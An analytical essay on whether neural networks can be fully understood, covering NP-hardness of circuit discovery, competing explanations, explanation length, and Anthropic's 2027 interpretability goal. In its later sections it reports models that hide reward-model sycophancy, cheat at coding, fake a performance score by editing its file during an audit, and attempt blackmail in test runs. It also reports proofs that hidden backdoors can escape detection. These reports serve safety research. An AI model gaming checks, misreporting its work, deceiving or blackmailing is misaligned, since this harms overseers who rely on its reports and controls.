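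Short time limits may also eliminate good projects that are slow. Suppose a promising project has the same chance each week of producing its first checkable result, and takes 26 weeks on average to do so. The chance that it produces nothing in four weeks (the original two plus a two-week extension) is exp(−4/26), or about 86%. For a project that takes two weeks on average, the chance is exp(−4/2), or about 14%. A field that applied the rule strictly would keep most quick projects and abandon most slow ones, and its published record would seem to show that slow projects rarely work. Allowing researchers to continue when they see signs of progress would reduce this problem only if slow projects show such signs early.

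Another concern is that success on tasks will replace understanding as the aim. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who study a model's internals must compete with simpler methods that don't require this extra work, so the projects that survive will be those that improve a score, whether or not they explain anything. The essay's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, announced in May 2026, which train a model to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions may include things the activations do not contain. The method might therefore help find problems without reliably explaining the mechanism.

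Google DeepMind argues that proxy tasks can test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. The team admits that this test was imperfect because the data available to the investigators included some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could do much of the investigation with a good search tool. The team also warns against optimising too hard for any one task, because a lie detector could score perfectly by catching only models that write "I should lie now", and then miss real deception.

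In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Jacob Steinhardt proposed a middle position between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. He thinks pragmatic researchers pay too little attention to how networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones, and that ambitious interpretability is "very indirect and potentially impossible". He would instead train AI assistants to understand other models. In his group's version, one part of the assistant compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another part uses only that list to predict the model's behaviour and answer people's questions. The training task gives a clear measure of progress, and the assistant should improve with more data and computation.

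In the best case, the assistant would understand the model completely, while people received only the answers they asked for. That could satisfy Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding, which is based on prediction, but not Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's, which requires algorithms that people can understand. People would also still have to check the assistant. Accurate predictions would show that its list of concepts contained useful information, but not that the model used those concepts to produce its behaviour.

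## Mathematical limits: hardness, non-uniqueness and explanation length

Google DeepMind's team stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering but said it couldn't rule out success. Only a proof could rule it out, because a proof would also cover methods nobody has tried. The mathematical arguments against full understanding concern how hard explanations are to find, whether a network has only one explanation, and how long it has to be.

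### Why small circuits are hard to find

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied one of the most basic tasks in circuit research, which is to find a small part of a network that is enough to produce its output. They measured a circuit's size in neurons and treated all neurons outside it as removed. For a plain layered network M, an input x and a number u, they asked:

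Is there a circuit C in M, with at most u neurons, such that C(x) = M(x)?

A stricter version requires C and M to agree on every possible input, not just on x.

One could answer the question about x by trying every set of neurons, but a network with n neurons has 2ⁿ sets, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. Adolfi and colleagues proved that both versions of the circuit question are NP-hard, which means that such a method for either version would also lead to one for each of thousands of well-known problems that have none so far. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

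One of their proofs turns a well-known NP-hard problem, finding large groups of mutual friends, into the problem of finding the smallest circuit. Suppose five people have six friendships among them, and the question is whether any three of them are all friends with one another. The corresponding network has 13 neurons: an input, one for each person, one for each friendship and an output. A friendship neuron switches on only if the neurons for both friends are on, and the output neuron needs three friendship neurons to be on. A circuit of eight neurons (the input, three people, three friendships and the output) can work only if the three friendships connect just three people, who must then all be friends. In general, a group of k mutual friends corresponds to a circuit with k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. A fast way to find the smallest circuit would therefore be a fast way to find large groups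 of mutual friends.

Some NP-hard problems, called fixed-parameter tractable, become manageable when one quantity stays small. If circuit finding were one of them, with circuit size as the small quantity, finding 10 neurons among 10,000 might take 2¹⁰ × 10,000 steps, or about 10 million. Trying every set of 10 would take about 3 × 10³³ checks. Adolfi and colleagues showed that circuit finding almost certainly isn't fixed-parameter tractable, even if the circuit's size, the number of inputs and outputs, and the weights all stay small.

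Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't make the problem easy either. Unless the standard conjectures are false, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within, for example, five neurons of the smallest. The proof joins six copies of a hard network, so a method that used at most five extra neurons in total would have to find the smallest circuit for at least one copy. There is also no fast method that can guarantee a circuit within an arbitrarily small percentage of the smallest size. But this second result doesn't exclude a fast method that always finds a circuit at most three times as large as necessary, which might still be small enough to read.

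These limits would apply equally to AI systems doing the research. They also weaken the argument from access that Potts and Goodfire make. Researchers can switch off any neuron, but being able to do so doesn't show which of the 2ⁿ combinations of n neurons to try.

### The questions that stay tractable

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended the analysis to many other questions researchers ask about circuits. The table lists some of them. "NP-complete" means that a problem is NP-hard but a proposed answer is quick to check.

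| Question | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Harder still |
| Can switching off at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can copying at most u activations from a run on another input transfer that run's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a set of at most u neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
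| Which neurons are active for one set of inputs and not for another? | Tractable | Unknown |
| What is one sufficient circuit that contains at least one indispensable neuron? | Tractable | Unknown |

The top right-hand problem is harder because even checking a proposed circuit requires considering every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail on other inputs.

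It is also tractable to check whether a network's answer stays the same when any combination of neurons from a small chosen set is removed. A set of twenty neurons has only about a million subsets, which a computer can test one by one.

The circuit in the last row is called quasi-minimal. To find one, researchers can remove neurons in any order until the output changes, then put the last neuron back. Only that neuron is guaranteed to be indispensable, and the circuit may also contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful.

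A made-up network with four hidden neurons shows how this happens. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(b − a)

h₃ = ReLU(a + b)

h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = 1 if h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ > 0.5, otherwise 0

The neurons h₁ and h₂ each detect one input without the other, and could compute XOR by themselves. So could h₃ and h₄, because h₃ counts how many inputs are 1 and h₄ cancels the count when both are 1.

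Suppose a researcher tries switching off each neuron once, and leaves it off if all four answers stay correct. Going from h₁ to h₄ produces the circuit {h₃, h₄}. Going from h₄ to h₁ produces {h₁, h₂, h₄}, in which h₄ is useless. The researcher keeps h₄ at first because the network still needs it to cancel h₃, then removes h₃ and never tests h₄ again.

A widely used method for automated circuit discovery, published by Arthur Conmy and colleagues in 2023, also removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it finds interesting circuits because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. That would also explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts and vary with the settings. Consistent with this argument, some published circuits work almost as well without a fifth of their connections.

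### Worst cases and trained networks

An NP-hardness proof concerns the worst cases, which here are networks constructed to encode a known NP-hard problem. Training might never produce networks like these.

A hardness proof can be a poor guide to whether a task is feasible in practice, as the history of neural networks shows. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a three-neuron network can fit a set of examples perfectly is NP-complete. Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of weights, because they need good solutions to the problems they have, not perfect solutions to every problem.

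Researchers can get around the circuit results in similar ways. When a question is NP-complete, they can translate it into a standard logic problem and use existing solvers, which often do well in practice. They can also relax the requirements. Some of the proofs use networks with yes-or-no outputs and require the circuit to match them exactly, whereas researchers studying circuits in language models accept a circuit that roughly preserves a score. Adolfi and colleagues suggest studying whether approximate outputs make the problem easier, though they warn that continuous outputs don't necessarily help.

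They accept that trained networks may have an internal structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it, because present methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence is weak, since poor methods would give the same results on networks whose circuits were easy to find. Training did produce a structure that people could find in the modular addition network, but that is only one small network.

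A proof about the networks that training typically produces would be much stronger evidence if it showed that finding even a rough explanation is hard for most of them. Such a proof would require a mathematical description of what training produces, which nobody has for large language models. ARC is working toward the opposite result. In one version of its conjecture, finding an explanation should take about as much compute as training did.

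The hardness results therefore justify giving up on finding a method that identifies the smallest circuit in every network, but not giving up on full understanding. Adolfi and colleagues similarly say the results should not paralyse interpretability research, and recommend looking for properties of real networks that a method could exploit.

Two papers from February 2026 pursue guarantees despite the hardness results. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* develops automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. *Certified Circuits* describes a procedure that can be added to any discovery method to guarantee that the circuit is robust to changes in the set of examples. In tests on two image models and GPT-2 with four discovery methods, its circuits were smaller than uncertified ones, reproduced behaviour better and held up better on unfamiliar data. But a stable circuit may not be unique,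 since a method could reliably pick the same circuit out of several that work equally well.

### Several explanations of one network

Of the 16 possible sets of hidden neurons in the XOR network, six give the right answer for all four inputs. Two of the six, {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}, contain no unnecessary neurons and have no neurons in common. They suggest different explanations. The first checks for "a but not b" or "b but not a", while the second checks for "at least one, but not both".

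In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched for such alternatives in networks small enough that they could enumerate every candidate explanation. The networks were trained on logic functions such as XOR. The researchers used two strategies that match how people look for mechanisms in practice. The where-then-what strategy first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then works out what its parts mean. The what-then-where strategy starts with a possible algorithm and looks for activations that carry it out.

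Neither strategy led to a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. Different explanations of the same network can thus pass the usual tests. This problem differs from the discovery of the clock and pizza algorithms, where different networks had learned to add in different ways.

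The simplest reply is that researchers need stricter tests. In the XOR network, switching off h₁ and h₂ changes none of the answers, so an explanation based only on those two neurons is incomplete. Inputs other than 0 and 1 also distinguish the two explanations. If a and b are both 0.4, the circuit {h₁, h₂} gives 0, but the other circuit and the full network give 1. If a is 2 and b is 0, the circuit {h₃, h₄} gives 0, but the first circuit and the full network give 1. The two circuits seemed to be competing explanations only because each described part of the network, which contains both mechanisms and adds their results.

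A stricter test also helps interpret single neurons. The neuron h₃ could be an OR gate, since it is on whenever at least one input is 1, or a counter, since its activation is 2 when both inputs are 1. If researchers replace it with a real OR gate, which never goes above 1, the network still gets all four answers right.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a standard that would exclude the OR gate. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts closely match the network's activations at each layer, not just its outputs. The counter correctly predicts 2, but the OR gate predicts 1. They also argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation of this kind, given in terms of the structure the network has learned.

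But some stricter tests reject too much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something: the pattern must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and changing the pattern must be able to mislead the network. To test the second condition, researchers remove the information and check whether performance falls. In the XOR network, removing h₁, h₂ or h₃ alone doesn't change any of the four answers, so three of the four neurons would fail this test. Backup mechanisms in language models could cause the same mistake. Researchers can partly avoid it by removing groups of components, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of components.

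The other reply is that several explanations can be valid at once, and that an explanation only has to predict and control the network well enough for its purpose. Méloux and colleagues consider both this view and the case for stricter tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends partly on what someone wants to do with it. A rough explanation might be enough to steer a model, but two explanations that agree on every test and disagree on a new input are not interchangeable when the goal is to guarantee that the model never does something dangerous.

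Non-uniqueness is therefore a good reason to distrust an explanation that has passed only the usual tests. It would be a reason to give up on full understanding if explanations that passed the strictest possible tests still disagreed about important behaviour. Experiments on tiny logic networks can't establish such disagreement, because XOR has only four inputs and many wrong explanations pass. A larger task would exclude more of them, but a larger network also allows more candidate explanations, too many to enumerate.

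### The length of an explanation

Even if researchers could find the right explanation of a large model, it might be far too long for anyone to understand, as Hendrycks and Hiscott argue about models with a terabyte of weights. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a good explanation of all of a model's parts would probably be at most 1,000 times shorter than the model, because using human concepts saves only a limited amount of space. For a model with a trillion parameters, he estimates at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, at 10 bits per word.

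These figures imply only one bit of information per parameter:

10¹² bits / (1,000 × 10 bits per word) = 10⁸ words

If each parameter carried 16 bits, the explanation would be 3.2 million pages long. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need just over three years to read the shorter version and about 53 years to read the longer one. A team could read either, but no one person could keep all of it in mind.

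The factor of 1,000 is a guess, and mathematics alone doesn't support a particular figure. A counting argument shows that most possible networks have no short description, because there are far more long lists of weights than short texts. But training doesn't produce random weights, and an explanation can leave out differences between networks that behave almost identically.

Short descriptions aren't necessarily explanations, either. A training script of a few kilobytes, together with its random seed, could reproduce all the weights of the modular addition network, but someone reading the script wouldn't learn about the circles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly point out that compressing a file doesn't make its contents easier to understand. On their view, an explanation is a compression that helps people understand.

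A stronger argument that explanations must be long is based on how much information models store. If a model has memorised 10 million random seven-digit phone numbers, any account that predicts all its answers must contain about 230 million bits, or 29 megabytes, because random digits cannot be compressed. The mechanism might still be simple, though. An explanation could describe it as looking up a name in a table, and leave the table in a separate file. The length of the part that people need to read depends on how much of a model resembles a table and how much consists of unrelated rules.

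### Looking things up and ruling things out

People manage large amounts of detail by writing it down and looking up what they need. An explanation of a language model could work like an encyclopedia that people or computers consult one question at a time. How well this works depends on how many entries each question involves. If every feature depends on three earlier ones, tracing one back six steps leads to 3⁶, or 729, features at the last step. If every feature depends on 30, it leads to 30⁶, or 729 million.

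Researchers could measure this by asking the same kinds of question about models of increasing size and recording how many parts of the explanation each answer requires. If the number stayed roughly constant, the total length of the explanation would matter much less. If it grew with the model, storing the explanation externally would not help much, because almost every question would require most of it.

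One commenter on Gao's essay objected that hidden structure elsewhere in the model could overturn any answer found this way. This is true, since a claim that no part of a model does something is a claim about every part. But a person doesn't have to remember every part, because a computer can check each one and report a total.

Wu and colleagues' proofs for small networks already work this way. Suppose a model's preferred answer leads the next by 5 points, and each of 1,000 unexplained parts can change that lead by at most 0.001. Together they can change it by at most 1 point, so the preferred answer stays the same.

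The argument fails when there are too many parts. A million of them, each with an effect of at most 0.001, could together change the lead by 1,000, so the guarantee is useless. If their effects were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total would typically be about √1,000,000 × 0.001, or 1, and the answer almost certainly wouldn't change. But hidden structure would make the effects dependent, so an estimate that assumes independence can't be used to show that the remaining parts have no structure.

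In the worst case, it may be impossible to find a mechanism hidden in a network. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor, a secret way to change the network's output, in certain simple networks. No efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. This rules out an efficient general method for certifying that any given network is free of hidden mechanisms. However, the trainer plants the backdoor deliberately, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything like it.

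The rejoinder is therefore strong against anyone who wants certainty about every possible input, but weaker against someone who wants to explain how a model usually reaches its answers or to find a mechanism that contributes a lot to its behaviour. The unexplained parts can make such an explanation less certain without making it useless.

Computational irreducibility is the related claim that one has to run a large AI system to find out what it will do. It has not been proved for large trained networks, and it concerns only prediction. Ecologists who consider ecosystems irreducible still think people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight. Explanations of this kind might be enough to learn why a model made a particular mistake.

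### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

All these arguments allow that adequate explanations of neural networks might exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture that such explanations exist the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the conjecture is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define the suitable kind, a class of intelligences whose knowledge is comparable in complexity.

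They describe the opposite possibility in terms of concepts. A network and people have different sets of concepts. With good teaching and enough effort, people could learn some of the concepts that only the network has. The ones that no teaching could convey are called alien concepts. If a network relies heavily on alien concepts, no faithful explanation of it in human terms exists, and fully understanding it is infeasible in principle.

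The idea has a precedent in computer science, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that people are similarly universal explainers, who can understand anything that can be understood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a precise version of this claim, but they say they give no arguments for its truth. They claim only that if even the weak principle is false, researchers should consider doing something else.

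This is close to a criterion for giving up because it identifies in advance which discovery would matter, but it doesn't specify what would count as making that discovery. The strong principle allows people as much time as they need, as well as memory aids and other tools, so a person could work through every multiplication in a network by hand. The principle is trivially true if that counts as understanding, but very probably false for large models if understanding means keeping the whole explanation in mind. The interesting version of the principle lies between these two, and nobody has stated it precisely.

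The hardness results don't refute the principle, because an explanation can exist even if it is extremely hard to find. A 200,000-page explanation wouldn't refute it either if people could use it with tools. To refute the strong form directly, someone would have to identify one important concept in a network and show that no possible explanation could convey it to people. Failing to teach people the concept would be weak evidence, because the teaching might have been bad.

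Researchers have begun to test whether people can learn machine concepts. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that did not seem to appear in human games. They showed examples to four grandmasters, who then did better on new positions that involved the same concepts. This is evidence that people can learn some machine concepts that are new to them. But the researchers had selected only concepts they could teach to another AI system, which may have excluded the hardest ones. A fairer test would choose concepts at random, weighted by how much they affect the network's behaviour.

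The weak principle needs a measure of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained, but that share can be high while an explanation leaves out what makes a model capable. A better test might be to give people an explanation, tools and a fixed amount of time, then have them predict what the network will do after an intervention they haven't seen. If their accuracy stopped improving well below a threshold set in advance, even with better explanations and more time, that would count against the principle. The test would need a control, such as a network of similar size with a known mechanism that the same teaching methods can convey. Without one, low accuracy might only reflect the limits of the teaching.

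## Anthropic's goal for 2027 and what a missed deadline would show

The Principle of Explanatory Optimism has no deadline, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has set one for a more modest aim. On 24 April 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic aimed to reach, by 2027, the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

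Amodei would also "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), interpretability will be "a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI". He calls this an "MRI for AI". Anthropic eventually wants a checkup that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a new model, including tendencies to lie or seek power.

Neither aim requires full mechanistic understanding, just as doctors can find a tumour with an MRI scan without knowing how the brain produces thoughts. Readers can easily miss this because Amodei begins his essay with a more ambitious MRI, one that "would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Gülen (2025) correctly reported that the goal was to detect most problems, but the headline, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, suggests something closer to full understanding.

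### What would count as meeting the goal

"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Amodei doesn't list the problems that count, and he gives no detection rate or limit on false alarms. He also doesn't say whether interpretability has to find the problems without other methods.

False alarms matter a lot when problems are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain a problem, and a tool flags 90 of those 100 along with 5% of the harmless ones. Only about 15% of its 585 alarms are then real.

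A fair test might use 40 models, half of them with a planted problem, and auditors who don't know which half. Anthropic could claim success if the auditors found well over half of the problems and wrongly flagged no more than one or two of the normal models. But planted problems may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

Nobody knows the total number of accidental problems, so researchers can only estimate what share a tool has found, for example by comparing it with a second method. If behavioural tests find 30 problems and interpretability finds 12 of those 30, its detection rate is about 40%. The true rate is probably lower, because both methods are likely to find the most conspicuous problems.

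Anthropic's interpretability goal has no test as clear as those it has set for some other goals. In the May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, Anthropic planned to develop a way of attacking its own safeguards by January 2027 that outperformed the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. In October Anthropic reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and marked the goal as complete.

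### Attribution graphs

Amodei's optimism rested partly on new results about circuits. A month before his essay, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes from one particular prompt to its next token.

To build one, the researchers first train a substitute for the model's neuron layers, similar to a sparse autoencoder except that it reproduces what the layers compute, using 30 million features. For each prompt, they add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the substitute and the real model, and copy the real model's attention patterns without explaining them. They then calculate how strongly each feature affects later ones, remove the weak connections and group related features by hand.

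For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut that skips the Texas step operates at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the real model by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento".

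Some of these checks are weaker than they look because the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer. This guarantees that some effects before that layer agree with the graph, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's output.

The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, which falls far short of full understanding.

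A 25% chance of success per prompt could still be enough to detect a problem that affects many prompts. If the chances were independent, ten prompts would reveal the problem with a probability of 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. But the failures are probably related. If the substitute has no feature for a certain kind of deception, trying more prompts won't help.

### Auditing games and the Jacobian lens

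An auditing game tests detection more directly. One team gives a model a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it. In the game Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025, the model had learned that the systems scoring its answers had biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It catered to these biases and concealed that it was doing so.

Several teams found out what was wrong, and Amodei writes that some of them made productive use of interpretability tools. This is good evidence that the tools can help with a real investigation, but weak evidence about the 2027 goal. There was only one flawed model, and every team knew it had a flaw, so the game couldn't measure false alarms. Clues from outside interpretability can also account for much of a team's success, as Google DeepMind's team found with suspicious training documents in a test of this kind.

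In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that they also tried on the chocolate-favouring model. The Jacobian lens turns a model's activations into a list of words that the model is inclined to produce, either immediately or later. To build it, the researchers measure how a small change to the activations in one layer alters those in the final layer, for the current token and later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J. The score for each word is then

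word scores = W × norm(J × h)

where h is the list of activations, "norm" rescales the result, and W is the table the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a simple example. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, Claude answered 6.

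The patterns the lens reads never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. But when the researchers removed the most active ones, the model still wrote fluently but could do almost no multi-step reasoning. So an explanation could cover 90% of the variance and still miss most of what matters for reasoning. It also means that a tool could find important problems even if it reads at most 10% of the variance.

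For the flawed model from the auditing game, the lens's top 25 words consistently included "reward" or "bias", even on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a normal model. The logit lens, an older method, found neither word in the flawed model.

This result is more impressive than a single steered answer, but the test wasn't blind. The researchers knew the hidden objective and counted two words that fitted it. An auditor who didn't know it would have to notice those words among many ordinary ones, such as "chat" and "assistant". The choice of prompts also matters. A second model, whose training led it to cheat at coding tasks, produced words like "fake" and "secretly" on ordinary coding requests, but no such signal on other subjects.

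The lens has also been useful on commercial models. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the file containing the score instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens while the model typed the false numbers. This is evidence about what the model was representing, but a person could have caught the cheating by reading the record of the model's actions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing words such as "fake" and "fictional" raised attempted blackmail from 0 to 13 of 180 test runs, which supports the earlier steering result.

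Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model. It reads single tokens, so it can miss a concept with no one-token name, and it doesn't show how concepts fit together. Some of its lists make no sense to people. Well-practised misbehaviour might also bypass these patterns, as fluent writing does.

A reader on the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face asked in *J-Space* (2026) what was new, since Anthropic had already traced hidden reasoning in 2025. The method is new, but both papers mainly present selected cases, so they can't show whether researchers are detecting a growing share of problems.

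### From research to routine safety checks

Anthropic now uses interpretability when it assesses new models. Its roadmap set a goal that by 1 October 2026 these assessments would draw on interpretability findings and researchers would validate the methods on intentionally misaligned models. In an update on 19 October, Anthropic wrote that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, included evidence from interpretability. It had also used misaligned models to challenge its safety arguments, though less extensively than intended.

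Anthropic then retired the goal in its current form while it considers which alignment goals are most effective. Neither version of the roadmap mentions the 2027 interpretability goal, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have restated, revised or withdrawn it by December 2026.

Anthropic has included interpretability in every recent system card, which shows that the company finds it useful. But the update doesn't include a count of the problems that were found or missed using interpretability, so it is unclear how close Anthropic is to detecting most problems. Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the important failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

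The same update says that Anthropic had been reviewing a sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Anthropic stopped running this safety check routinely because the review found nothing that existing checks weren't already catching. By the same standard, it would be reasonable to stop using a particular interpretability tool if, over many audits, it found nothing that was missed by methods that take less work.

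### What follows from a missed or met goal

A missed deadline is strong evidence against the forecast behind it. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two views of Anthropic's methods. On the fast view they have a 70% chance of meeting the goal by the end of 2027, and on the slow view they have a 10% chance. If Anthropic misses the goal, the probability of the fast view falls to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%

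The effect on the probability that large models can be fully understood is much smaller. Suppose the chance of meeting the goal is 40% if they can be and 30% if they can't. From even odds, missing the goal would lower that probability to 46%, and meeting it would raise it to 57%. The two chances are close because detecting problems doesn't depend much on explaining everything else the model does. A simple detector might find most deceptive answers without anyone knowing how the model produces them.

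The size of the miss also matters. If the detection rate had risen from 20% to 45% in 20 months, the same pace would take it past 50% in another five months. If it had risen only from 5% to 6%, the methods would seem to have stalled. Without measuring the detection rate, we couldn't tell these cases apart when the deadline passed.

A company can also miss a deadline for reasons other than the difficulty of the work. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed part of a security project by more than four months because it had moved the resources to other security work. If it moved resources away from interpretability in the same way, a missed deadline would reflect the company's priorities more than the difficulty of the research.

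On Amodei's own forecasts, interpretability might not arrive in time. He thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, three to nine years before he expected his MRI to be ready. He suggested that restrictions on chip exports could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. Even a two-year lead would be shorter than the three-year gap, although 2026 and 2027 are his earliest dates for such systems and not necessarily his most likely ones.

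The 2027 goal matters because it is a smaller step that might come soon enough to help. Amodei says partial progress in the race still helps, since each advance makes it easier to find problems. Missing the goal would therefore be a good reason not to rely on interpretability for near-term safety decisions, but a weak reason to stop the research.

### Counting the work of AI systems

Deadlines and researcher-years are harder to interpret if AI systems do much of the research. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in some fields, including AI.

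Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and researchers were still finding them by hand in 2025. If each took one researcher-day, as in OpenAI's small sparse models, a million circuits would take about 4,300 researcher-years, or about 29 years for 150 people.

The earlier model of failed effort can include AI labour if e counts researcher-years instead of calendar years. The table starts from even odds and the estimate of 420 researcher-years by 2025. It then adds 750 researcher-years, for six months of work by AI systems equivalent to 1,500 researchers, and assumes that this work also fails. The "quick" and "slow" columns correspond to a T of 5 and 30 years for a field of 150 people.

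| Effort without success | Probability of feasibility if the work should be quick | If it should be slow |
|---|---|---|
| 420 human researcher-years | 36% | 48% |
| The same, plus 750 from AI systems | 17% | 44% |
| The same, if AI work counts for a tenth as much | 34% | 47% |

In the second row, six months of AI work provide more evidence than all earlier human work. Continued failure would become informative much sooner, and the decade that Hendrycks and Hiscott complain about would be only about a third of the total effort. The third row shows how much the result depends on the value of an AI researcher-year, which may be low if a thousand copies of one system try the same few ideas.

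Some parts of research also remain slow. Suppose a project takes eight months of coding and analysis, two months of waiting for experiments and two months of checking by people. If AI makes the coding and analysis 20 times faster, the project still takes 4.4 months, which is less than three times as fast. And if AI speeds up the development of more capable models by the same factor, the speedup doesn't help interpretability catch up with them.

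Evidence from 2026 shows that AI systems can do some safety research well. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* reported that Anthropic's agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The automated attacks on Anthropic's safeguards took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bug bounty. However, neither project was interpretability research, and both had results that are fairly easy to score, such as whether an attack gets past a safeguard.

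Explanations are harder to score. Automated descriptions of features scored almost as well on random networks as on trained ones, so an AI system working to raise such a score could produce millions of convincing descriptions that reveal nothing about what a model learned. More labour would then make the problem worse by adding more misleading descriptions.

Work on automating interpretability is at an earlier stage. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, by Fazl Barez (January 2026), proposes agents that would form a hypothesis about a model's mistake, locate the parts of the model responsible, change them and check for side effects. A doctor, for example, could ask why a model had diagnosed iron deficiency, spot a wrong assumption about the patient and request a correction. Barez would judge explanations by whether they help experts catch errors, which is a better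 test than whether they sound right. The paper is a research plan and does not present a finished system.

Barez cites evidence that models trained to explain their own computations explain them better than other models do. He also warns that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what happens inside it. Using AI systems as researchers adds a further risk if those systems have flaws. In another 2026 study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

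Known-answer tests could help with both problems. People could secretly mix networks with known circuits, and random networks with no learned circuits, into the models they give to the AI systems doing the research. If those systems found only 20% of the known circuits, even a million researcher-years of failure on a real model might only show that they were all making the same mistake.
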